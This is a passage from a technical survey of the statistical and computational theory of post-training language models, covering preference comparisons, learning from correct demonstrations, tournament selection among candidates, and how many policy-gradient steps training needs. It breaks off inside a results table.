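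The first batch still has to contain about $C$ comparisons, because nothing useful happens until the base model has produced some informative pairs. The formulas also assume that β is about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range. Without that assumption, the batch size in the theorem grows by a factor of $e^{4\beta R}$. The largest possible reward gap in this setting is $2\beta R$, so this is the same factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ as before. On-policy sampling improves coverage, but the theorem doesn't show that it avoids the flat part of the logistic function. (Whether coverage can also get worse as a penalised policy trains is a question for the section on training steps.)

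Kim and colleagues conclude that if coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, the best schedule has a large first batch to overcome poor coverage, smaller batches after it, and a large final batch for precision. A contract for equal weekly batches, like those Lambert describes, would then buy too few labels at the beginning and end and too many in between.

They also propose a way to avoid the coefficient $C$. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance so that its responses cover every direction in feature space. Two rounds of on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each are then enough to reach error $\varepsilon$, measured on the target policy's own responses. Two rounds suit human labellers much better than a new batch after every update. But finding the fixed distribution requires solving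 an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for free text. Labellers would also spend half their time on responses chosen for their unusual features, including many responses that no sensible policy would give.

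## Prompts with many acceptable responses

Most of the bounds so far measure a policy against the single best response to each prompt. This is stricter than necessary for text, because a question with one good answer usually has a great many, which differ in approach, wording or punctuation. A prompt's acceptable set contains all the responses that count as good. The true reward is then 1 for a response in the set and 0 for any other. If every prompt has at least one acceptable response, the suboptimality ε is the share of prompts on which the policy's response is unacceptable.

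Finding one acceptable response can take far fewer labels than finding all of them. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, 100 of them are acceptable, and a labeller can always tell whether a response is acceptable. Finding one acceptable response by checking in random order takes about ten labels on average. Finding all 100 takes about 1,000 labels, because labelling one response gives no information about the others. Ranking all 1,000 from best to worst takes at least 8,500 comparisons, even without labelling errors, because each comparison gives at most one bit of information and there are 1,000! possible orders.

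With many prompts, the gap between the data needed to learn every acceptable response and the data needed to learn just one can be unlimited. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with infinitely many prompts, each of which accepts either responses 1 and 2 or responses 1 and 3, in no particular pattern. Nobody can predict the whole set for a new prompt, but a policy that always gives response 1 is never wrong and needs no data.

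### Choosing among candidates

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a system that learns to choose among a base model's responses without changing the model. They assume that for each prompt, the base model gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ. There can be any number of acceptable responses, because only their total probability matters.

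For training, the base model generates $k$ responses to each of $m$ prompts, and the learner sees which of them are acceptable. The base model then generates $k$ candidates for a new prompt, and the system has to pick an acceptable one without any labels. The method works as follows:

1. Pick two of the $k$ responses to each training prompt at random, and discard the pair unless exactly one of the two is acceptable.
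2. From the remaining pairs, learn a comparator, a function that takes a prompt and two responses and picks one of them.
3. For a new prompt, apply the comparator to every pair of candidates, give the winner of each pair one point, and return a candidate with the most points.

The comparator can be unreliable on pairs of equal quality without causing an unacceptable response to win. Suppose 4 of 37 candidates are acceptable and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Each acceptable candidate beats all 33 unacceptable ones, so it gets at least 33 points. An unacceptable candidate loses to all 4 acceptable ones, so it gets at most 32 points and can't win.

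The method uses only two of the $k$ labels on each training prompt. A single comparison would give the same information if the labeller could declare a tie, so $m$ is in effect the number of comparisons. Many of these comparisons are wasted because they are ties, which make up 82% of the pairs if exactly 10% of the base model's responses are acceptable.

### The alignment dimension

The number of comparisons needed depends on how many pairs have verdicts that are independent of one another. Take $d$ pairs of responses, where the $i$-th pair consists of two responses, $y_i^{(0)}$ and $y_i^{(1)}$, to a prompt $x_i$. A reward class shatters these pairs if, for every way of naming one winner per pair, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. In symbols, for every choice of $b_1,\dots,b_d\in\{0,1\}$ there is an $r$ in the class with

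$$r\big(x_i,y_i^{(b_i)}\big)=1\quad\text{and}\quad r\big(x_i,y_i^{(1-b_i)}\big)=0\quad\text{for all } i.$$

The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that the class shatters.

For a small example, take two prompts, each with a short and a long response, and suppose that exactly one of the two is acceptable on each prompt. If the prompts have nothing to do with each other, the class contains four reward functions:

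| Reward function | Acceptable on prompt 1 | Acceptable on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | Short | Short |
| $r_2$ | Short | Long |
| $r_3$ | Long | Short |
| $r_4$ | Long | Long |

Every combination of winners occurs, so the class shatters both pairs and $d=2$. With a million such prompts, $d$ would be a million. If the labellers prefer either short responses for every prompt or long ones for every prompt, only $r_1$ and $r_4$ remain. Then $d=1$ however many prompts there are, and one comparison determines the preferred response to every prompt.

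Shattering $d$ pairs requires at least $2^d$ reward functions, so a class of a million functions has an alignment dimension of at most 19. The dimension also stays small for linear rewards, where a response is acceptable if a weighted sum of its features reaches some threshold. On any one prompt, an acceptable response has a higher sum than an unacceptable one wherever the threshold lies, so the comparator has to learn only the weights. The alignment dimension is therefore at most the number of features, even if the threshold changes unpredictably from prompt to prompt.

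Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a reward class is learnable in this setting exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. For $d\ge1$, their method returns an acceptable response on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new prompts, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$k\ge\frac1\gamma\log\frac2\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge C\,\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\log^2\frac{dk}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

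where $C$ is a universal constant.

### Why more candidates raise the bound

If γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the first condition gives $k=37$. Then $k^2/\varepsilon$ is about 27,000, so $m$ is of order $27{,}000d$ before constants and logarithms. The squared logarithm multiplies this by 44 even when $d=1$.

The proof allows a 5% chance of error, half for theχance that none of the 37 candidates is acceptable and half for the chance that the comparator misjudges some mixed pair. The first chance is at most $0.9^{37}$, or about 2%. For the second, 37 candidates form 666 pairs, so each pair is allowed an error probability of one in 27,000, and learning a comparator that accurate takes a number of examples proportional to 27,000. Doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the number of pairs and therefore the training bound.

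A weak base model requires more comparisons for the same reason. With γ = 0.01, the system needs 369 candidates, and $m$ rises to about 2.7 million times $d$.

Extra candidates probably do not make the task harder. A developer with 74 candidates can ignore half of them and run the tournament on the other 37 with the same comparator. The factor $k^2$ comes from adding up the error probabilities of all the pairs, as if every misjudged pair led to a bad choice. The lower bound in the same paper shows only that about $d/(4k^2)$ training prompts can be too few, and it falls as $k$ grows because each prompt then supplies more labels. For $k=37$, the two bounds leave a range from $d/5{,}500$ to $27{,}000\,d$ training prompts. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave the best possible rate open.

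### Three reward classes that defeat simpler methods

Hanneke, Wang and Xu learn a comparator rather than a reward function that predicts which responses are acceptable. Three examples show why they don't use the more obvious method of learning such a function and then returning a response it accepts.

In the first, every prompt has two responses, A and B. A is always acceptable, while B is acceptable on some prompts and not on others, without any pattern. The classical measure of how hard such yes-or-no labels are to learn is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. It is infinite here, because the labels of B can follow any pattern. The alignment dimension is zero, because no reward function accepts B and rejects A. The system needs no training data, since it can return A whenever A is among the candidates, and B otherwise. If only B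 appears, B is very probably acceptable, because the candidates nearly always include an acceptable response. Yet a learner that fits a reward function to the labels may choose one that accepts both responses on every new prompt. If it breaks these ties in favour of B, and B is unacceptable on all the new prompts, it is always wrong.

Better tie-breaking would solve that learner's problem, but no method that fixes a yes-or-no reward function before seeing the candidates succeeds on the second example. The responses can be pictured as summaries of 1 to 101 sentences. A summary is acceptable up to a maximum length that varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, and the base model produces a summary that is either exactly that length or one sentence longer. Choosing the shorter candidate is always right, and the alignment dimension is again zero. But a learned yes-or-no function would have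 to place its cut-off exactly between the two lengths on a prompt it has never seen. If the maximum is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 100 and ties are broken at random, the function picks the wrong summary at least 49.5% of the time. (The paper puts the error at no less than 50%, which is slightly too high.) A reward that decreased with length would succeed here, but whether learning a real-valued reward and then optimising it works in general remains open.

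Pessimism, which ranks responses by the lowest reward still consistent with the data, solves the second example because every reward function that accepts at least one of the two candidates accepts the shorter one. On the third example, even pessimism fails. This example is the same as the first, except that A and B swap roles on one unknown prompt. Given a new prompt and both candidates, the learner can't rule out that only A is acceptable, or that this is the exceptional prompt and only B is. The lowest possible reward is therefore 0 for both, and pessimism gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing A is sensible because it is wrong on at most one prompt, and if that prompt were common, the training data would probably have revealed it. The alignment dimension of this example is 1.

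These reward classes are artificial, but the weakness they expose is general. It may be impossible to predict whether a given response is acceptable, even when it is easy to tell which of two responses is the safer choice.

### What the tournament theorem assumes

The theorem requires binary, noise-free labels and a true reward that belongs to the class. Human comparisons are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller would prefer a response with reward 1 to one with reward 0 only 73% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 500 votes per pair to distinguish such pairs from ties and get all 27,000 right with high probability. Repeated votes would not help when labellers disagree about what is acceptable.

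Noise-free binary labels are more realistic when a program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code, and Hanneke, Wang and Xu say their theory fits such tasks. But a developer who can still run the checker when a user asks a question could check the 37 candidates without training anything. The theorem is most useful when reliable checking is possible during training but too slow or expensive afterwards.

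There is also a computational obstacle. To learn the comparator, the proof uses a method from learning theory, the one-inclusion graph, which considers all the ways in which the reward class could label the training pairs and the new pair together. Nobody could run it on a large neural network. Finally, the system selects responses and doesn't learn to write them, so it can't help on a prompt where the base model never succeeds. (The policy's probability of an acceptable response also affects how many gradient steps training takes.)

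### Learning from correct answers alone

Each answer that people write for fine-tuning a base model is a demonstration. It shows one acceptable response but not which other responses are acceptable. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what can be learned from such data when the true reward is known only to belong to a finite list $\mathcal R$ of candidates.

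The usual method, choosing the policy by maximum likelihood, can fail even with two reward functions and two responses. Suppose one function accepts only response 0, the other accepts both responses, and the first is correct. Every demonstration then shows response 0, which fits both functions. Even if it considers only policies whose responses are all acceptable under one of the two functions, maximum likelihood can choose a policy that gives response 0 on the prompts in the data and response 1 on every new prompt, because no other policy fits the data better. Always giving response 0 would have been right under both functions.

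Limiting the learner to policies that choose uniformly from an acceptable set doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one candidate set has 100 responses, the other has 101, and they share only one. If the larger set is correct and the demonstrator always gives the shared response, the smaller set makes the data more probable, because 1/100 is more than 1/101. Maximum likelihood then picks the smaller set, and the policy is right only 1% of the time. In general, Joshi and colleagues show that for most prompts the restricted learner gives some acceptable response a probability of at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the largest acceptable set. This guarantee is weak when $\kappa$ is in the thousands.

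Another method is to give the response accepted by most of the reward functions that still fit the demonstrations. This method eventually learns, but each mistake may eliminate only one function, so the number of demonstrations it needs can be proportional to the number of candidate functions.

Joshi and colleagues reduce this to the logarithm by weighting the votes. Each reward function starts with weight 1. For each training prompt, the learner gives the response accepted by the functions with the most total weight. It then sees a demonstration, but never finds out whether its own response was acceptable. It removes every function that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's response.

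The proof is short. Let $a$ be the weight of the functions that accept only the demonstration, $b$ the weight of those that accept only the learner's response, and $c$ the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the response with the most weight, so $a\le b$. After the update, the total weight is $2a+c$, which is no more than the $a+b+c$ that these functions had before. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal R|$. Meanwhile, the true reward function always accepts the demonstration, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's response is unacceptable. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, so

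$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many prompts it sees.

To turn this into a policy, the learner goes through $m$ demonstrations once and then answers each new prompt with the weights from a randomly chosen point in the run. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality is at most

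$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal R|+12\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough, counting the bound's constants. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses or the size of the acceptable set.

Ordinary fine-tuning by maximum likelihood has a similar guarantee when the demonstrator's way of writing belongs to a small class of policies. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct is simple, which they argue is a weaker assumption, at least when the demonstrations are always correct. For example, if every response is acceptable, a learner that knows this needs no data, although no amount of data would let it copy the demonstrator's style on prompts it has never seen. However, their learner has to keep a weight for every reward function and search all possible responses for the one with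 the most support. This is impractical for a large network, so the result is about how much data the task requires, not how to train a model.

### Returning several responses

Some systems return several responses and let the user choose, or run each one through a checker. Researchers evaluate such systems with pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ responses is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues extend their learner to this case and lower the maximum number of mistakes to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal R|$, where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate functions. With a million candidates, nine responses per prompt reduce the maximum from 19 mistakes to 6. They prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

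A second response brings a larger gain when the demonstrations are imperfect. If nothing is known about the demonstrator's quality and the goal is only to match it, the single-response bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the example above needs about 1.3 million demonstrations instead of 5,300. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a single-response learner can't avoid this rate in general, but that any $k\ge2$ brings it back to $1/\varepsilon$. Their bound is

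$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{3\log|\mathcal R|}{\log k}+3\log\frac1\delta+1\right),$$

which comes to about 1,400 demonstrations for two responses and 560 for ten.

Their explanation uses one prompt with two responses, exactly one of which is acceptable. The demonstrator gives the acceptable one with probability $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$. A learner that returns one response has to work out which one the demonstrator favours. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 150 demonstrations when ε = 0.05 and 3,700 when ε = 0.01. A learner that returns both needs no demonstrations, because it always includes the acceptable one.

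The example also shows that pass@k is lenient, since returning two contradictory answers counts as a success even though someone still has to tell which is right. Chakraborty and Ma score the best of the $k$ responses without counting the effort or errors involved in choosing it, whereas in the tournament setting the whole task is to choose correctly. The benefit of large $k$ is also less secure than the benefit of $k=2$. If the learned policy has to match the demonstrator under every reward function on the list at once, the $1/\varepsilon$ rate still holds, but the $\log k$ factor saved can disappear.

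### How much the feedback reveals

Many natural classes of reward functions are infinite, so Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback for infinite classes in which each prompt has at most $\ell$ acceptable responses. The learner sees either the full set of acceptable responses, a yes or no on a response it proposes, or a single acceptable response from a demonstrator.

Demonstrations are much weaker than the other two, as an example with three responses shows. Normally, response 1 is acceptable on every prompt, and so is either 2 or 3, varying unpredictably from prompt to prompt. In one exceptional case, 1 is never acceptable and both 2 and 3 always are. Asking about response 1 on a single prompt reveals which situation holds, and the learner can then always be right by giving the same response to every prompt. But a demonstrator who never gives response 1 produces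 the same data in both situations. If the exceptional case has probability one third, each of the three responses is wrong on a new prompt with probability one third, however many demonstrations the learner has seen. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound for finite lists, because with $P$ prompts the class has $2^P+1$ reward functions, so the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

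In general, a demonstration can't distinguish between reward functions under which it is acceptable, so the learner needs responses that are acceptable under all of them. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to $\ell+1$ of its acceptable sets are learnable from full sets.

Even then, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $1/\varepsilon^\ell$, while about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets are enough. For $\ell=2$, imagine prompts arranged in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with two possible responses. For each prompt, a coin toss picks one response that is sure to be acceptable, and the demonstrator always gives that one. The other response is also acceptable, unless it is response 1 and the prompt is in a certain hidden row, or it is response 2 and the prompt is in a certain hidden column. The demonstrations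 give no information about the row or the column, so either response to an unseen prompt has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Getting the error rate well below that takes demonstrations on a large share of the 10,000 prompts, but a few hundred full sets would usually be enough to find both the row and the column.

The number of acceptable responses, $\ell$, can therefore appear as an exponent in a bound. For ordinary text, where $\ell$ may be in the thousands, an upper bound of $1/\varepsilon^\ell$ is too large to be useful. The matching lower bound is no reason for concern, because it applies to specially constructed classes and, with $\ell=1{,}000$, exceeds a trivial number only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00003.

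Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study similar kinds of feedback when prompts arrive one at a time and the learner must answer each before seeing the feedback. The next table lists each theory's assumptions. $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $N$ is the number of possible responses, and $d$ is a dimension of the reward class that each theory defines differently. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors.

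| Theory | Feedback on each training prompt | What counts as success | Training prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanneke, Wang and Xu | Which of $k$ base-model responses are acceptable | Picking an acceptable response from $k$ candidates | $k^2d/\varepsilon$ |
| Joshi and colleagues | One acceptable response | One acceptable response | $(\log M)/\varepsilon$ |
| Joshi and colleagues, pass@k | One acceptable response | At least one acceptable response among $k$ | $(\log M)/(\varepsilon\log (k+1))$ |
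| Chakraborty and Ma | One response of any quality | Best of $k\ge2$ responses matches the demonstrator | $(\log M)/(\varepsilon\log k)$ |
| Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues | The full acceptable set | One acceptable response | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues | Yes or no on one proposed response | One acceptable response | $Nd/\varepsilon$ |
| Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues | One acceptable response | One acceptable response | $d/\varepsilon^\ell$ |
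| Pour and colleagues | One acceptable response, with or without a verdict on the learner's own, or the full set | An acceptable response in each round | Limits on total mistakes instead |

The row for yes-or-no feedback has a factor of $N$ because that learner proposes responses uniformly at random, which is impractical for text. The tournament method avoids this factor by drawing proposals from a base model that already succeeds with probability γ.

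Every bound in the table that counts training prompts, except Chakraborty and Ma's, assumes error-free feedback and a true reward inside the class. Pour and colleagues show how much can change without the second assumption, using an example with one prompt, three responses and three reward functions, each of which rejects a different response. The acceptable set may now change from round to round, so no single function fits every round. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the number of rounds in which the best single function gets the acceptable set wrong.

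If the learner sees only one acceptable response per round, its regret over $T$ rounds can be at least $T/9$, or 1,000 mistakes in 9,000 rounds, and more data never lowers the rate. If it sees every acceptable response, its expected regret is at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, however many rounds there are. If it sees one acceptable response and also finds out whether its own response was acceptable, its regret in this example is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

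That is a reason to collect judgements of a model's own responses, as RLHF does, rather than rely on demonstrations alone. But the general version of the in-between bound also contains $\sqrt N$, so when there are too many possible responses to list, the bound doesn't guarantee that these judgements are enough.

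## How many training steps the policy needs

Once developers have a reward function, they need only generated responses and gradient steps to improve the policy. How many they need depends mainly on how often the policy already produces an optimal response.

### The chance of sampling an optimal response

Let $\mathcal Y^\star_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the highest reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a policy by its response coverage:

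$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^\star_x\mid x)}\right].$$

For a single prompt, response coverage is the average number of responses the policy must generate to get an optimal one, so smaller is better. (Data coverage is a property of the compared pairs.) Response coverage doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. If one in six of the base model's responses is optimal, its response coverage is 6, whether the prompt has ten possible responses or $10^{470}$. But a few hard prompts can dominate the average across prompts. A model that succeeds half the time on 99% of prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the rest has a response coverage of about 102.

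Best-of-N sampling uses the base model without training it. When a user asks a question, the system generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It fails only if none of them is optimal. If each response to a prompt is optimal with probability $p$, the probability that none is optimal is $(1-p)^N\le e^{-pN}\le 1/(pN)$. Averaged over prompts, the failure probability is at most $\mathcal C/N$. With $\mathcal C=6$ and $N=120$, the system fails at most 5% of the time.

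If every prompt has $p=1/6$, the bound is very cautious, because 17 responses already bring the failure rate below 5%. But the bound must also hold when $p$ varies between prompts. For example, a base model that always succeeds on 95.8% of prompts and has $p=1/120$ on the rest also has a response coverage of 6. With 120 responses per prompt, it fails on 1.5% of prompts.

Best-of-N repeats this work for every question. Training tries to make a single response good enough, usually with some form of policy gradient. The simplest form, REINFORCE, follows the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

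$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Training raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Under a binary reward, a response with reward 0 contributes nothing, so the estimated gradient is zero when no response in the batch earns a reward. If one response in 1,000 earns a reward, 60% of batches of 512, the batch size used for InstructGPT, produce no update. Many implementations first subtract the batch's average reward, but the gradient is still zero when every response in the batch has the same reward.

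Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but training samples from the current policy. A base model with good response coverage therefore helps training only as long as the policy keeps that coverage.

### How the best response can disappear while reward rises

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which REINFORCE does destroy it:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
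|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\varepsilon$ others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

Each response has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With exact gradients, one step changes the score of response $y$ by the learning rate times

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J(\pi)\big).$$

At the start, the average reward $J$ is about 0.5, and the rewards for responses 1 and 2 are above it by about the same amount. But response 2 is twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast, which makes it even more likely and increases its lead over response 1.

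When ε is tiny, the steps are small and there is no KL penalty, a short calculation gives the path. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, each divided by the total probability of the zero-reward responses. As long as the scores of the zero-reward responses barely move, $1/a-1/b$ keeps its initial value of 1.5. However large $b$ becomes, $a$ therefore never exceeds 2/3, and response 1 dwindles along with the worthless responses:

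| Average reward | Response 1 | Response 2 | Zero-reward responses | Response coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 6 |
| 0.71 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 7 |
| 0.91 | 5.4% | 86.0% | 8.6% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.65% | 98.4% | 1.0% | 150 |
| 0.999 | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 1,500 |

Response 1 starts to gain on response 2 only when the total probability of the zero-reward responses is less than about 6ε times response 1's probability. By then response 1 is very rare, and it recovers slowly because its probability is a factor in the gradient. With ε = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.2, raising its probability from 0.07% to 0.14% takes about 60,000 steps.

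The theorem covers any $\varepsilon\le1/64$, any learning rate $\alpha\le1/5$ and any strength of KL penalty towards the base model. If the policy stays within ε of the best reward from step $T$ onwards, then

$$T\ge\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

At some earlier step, the policy's response coverage must also have exceeded $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}/7$. Without a KL penalty, the lower bound on $T$ rises to $\frac{2}{315\alpha}e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. For $\alpha=1/5$, the two bounds are:

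| ε | Steps, any KL penalty | Steps, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 57 billion | about 10^270 |

The KL penalty can't prevent the collapse because its weight β must be below about 2.2ε for the policy to get within ε of the best reward here. With ε = 0.01, a thousandfold drop in response 1's probability adds only about 0.15 to its effective reward.

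A policy that always gives response 2 is only 3ε short of the best reward, so the exponential step count is less serious than it sounds. The policy needs that many steps only to close this last gap, and at ε = 0.01 the theorem rules out almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues also simulate a version with a larger gap, where the second response earns 0.8, a hundred others earn 0, and the base model gives the best response 1/16 of the time. With a learning rate of 1 and a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE plateaued before reaching an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Best-of-N would have a 95% chance of finding the best response in 47 samples.

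### Moving the reference policy

Their remedy is to use a strong KL penalty and, at regular intervals, reset the reference policy to the current policy. They call this approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Write $\eta=1/\beta$, as before. If training solved each round exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds would satisfy

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta r(x,y)},\qquad J^\star-J(\pi_t)\le\frac{\log\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}}{\eta t},$$

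where $J^\star$ is the best achievable reward. With $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$ and η = 1, getting within 0.01 takes 180 rounds.

A single round with a penalty $t$ times weaker has the same optimum as $t$ rounds with resets, so resets change only how the policy reaches it. In an exact round, a response's probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward, not its current probability, so the optimal responses never become less likely. In the simulation, resetting every 100 steps cut the number of steps to 2,911, and resetting every ten cut it to 520.

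Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if the errors are small enough, but for $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, their condition requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10^−9 of its target. When the condition is met, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does, but the theorem guarantees this for only about 80% of prompts.

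To count gradient steps, they assume a softmax policy that is linear in fixed features, and a reward that is linear in the same features:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta},\qquad r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\theta^\star.$$

This resembles training only the last layer of a network. Let $d$ be the number of features and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector times the length of $\theta^\star$. Writing $\mathcal C$ for the base model's response coverage, and leaving out constants and logarithms, three algorithms with resets have these guarantees:

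| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C B^3d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| KimiPO, modelled on the training of the Kimi language models | $\mathcal C^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $\mathcal C^{5/4}B^{7/2}d/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy, which fits reward differences between two responses | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

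For the one-prompt problem, $B$ is about 1.4, and the first row gives 17 million steps at ε = 0.01. The first row's figure stays above the proven minimum for REINFORCE with a KL penalty until ε falls to about 0.00006. The theorems prove that resets need fewer steps once ε is small enough, but the simulation is better evidence that they help at ordinary accuracy.

Some developers, including those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, already reset the reference model. Others drop the KL penalty and rely on clipping. Clipping limits how much the training objective can increase from making a response more likely than it was when the batch was generated. Researchers don't yet know whether clipping alone can preserve response coverage.

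### Prompts the base model almost never answers

If the base model always fails on some prompts, even a small share of them, its response coverage is infinite. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, use a quantile instead of an average, so the learner can fail on the hardest prompts. They assume each prompt has one correct response, $H$ tokens long, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the probability of a correct response that the base model exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. For example, if it answers correctly more than 0.1% of the time on 95% of prompts and less often than that on the rest, $Q(0.05)$ is 0.001.

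The policy is again linear in fixed features, this time token by token. Some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin of at least γ. A variant of policy gradient then brings the error rate down to ε with on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\,V^H\right\}+\frac1\varepsilon\right)\ \text{reward queries}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon}\ \text{gradient steps},$$

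up to logarithms. A reward query checks one response. On each prompt, the algorithm first tries the current policy's response. If that is wrong, it draws more responses, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit.

With γ = 0.05, ε = 0.05 and $Q=0.001$, the formulas give about 400,000 queries and 8,000 steps. If the base model does no better than random guessing on more than 5% of prompts, ten-token responses from a vocabulary of ten require about 4 trillion queries. The query count again depends on the number of possible responses, but only for prompts where the base model gives no useful guidance.

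A cleverer search can't avoid this in the worst case. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for some problems, every algorithm with access to the base model needs on the order of $1/(\gamma^2Q(\varepsilon))$ queries and $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts, up to logarithmic factors. Better pre-training doesn't help much either. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, any pre-training method can leave $Q(\varepsilon)$ as low as it would be under random guessing. With substantially more, ordinary pre-training reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ without reinforcement learning.

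An algorithm can avoid the barrier if it gets a process reward, a verdict after each token on whether the response is correct so far. It can then find the right tokens one at a time, which takes on the order of $VH$ tries instead of $V^H$, or 100 instead of 10 billion in the example. The proof assumes that these verdicts are always right. Jia and colleagues' result that whole-response labels can be nearly as informative as step labels doesn't remove the barrier, because it concerns the data needed to learn a reward, not the tries needed to find a correct response.

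In a synthetic test with 128-token responses, the base model gave the correct response less than once in $10^{12}$ tries on 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. After 4,000 steps with outcome rewards, it had not improved on any of the four, but process rewards raised its average success on them.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, generating 64 solutions to each. Post-training raised most of the likelihood quantiles, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. Those failures are weaker evidence of a barrier, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

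### Correct rankings with nearly equal scores

Even when the policy often produces good responses, training is slow if their rewards are barely higher than those of other responses. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank them the same way as rewards of 1 and 0, but make the gradient 50 times smaller. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart the rewards are by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

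"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a very inaccurate one can train it quickly. The result doesn't apply to best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

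To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with rewards that differed in accuracy and variance. An existing reward model played the part of the true reward and labelled the comparisons. They rescaled all the rewards to a common range, so the variances are comparable:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
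| Learned, half the pairs from the initial policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the initial policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
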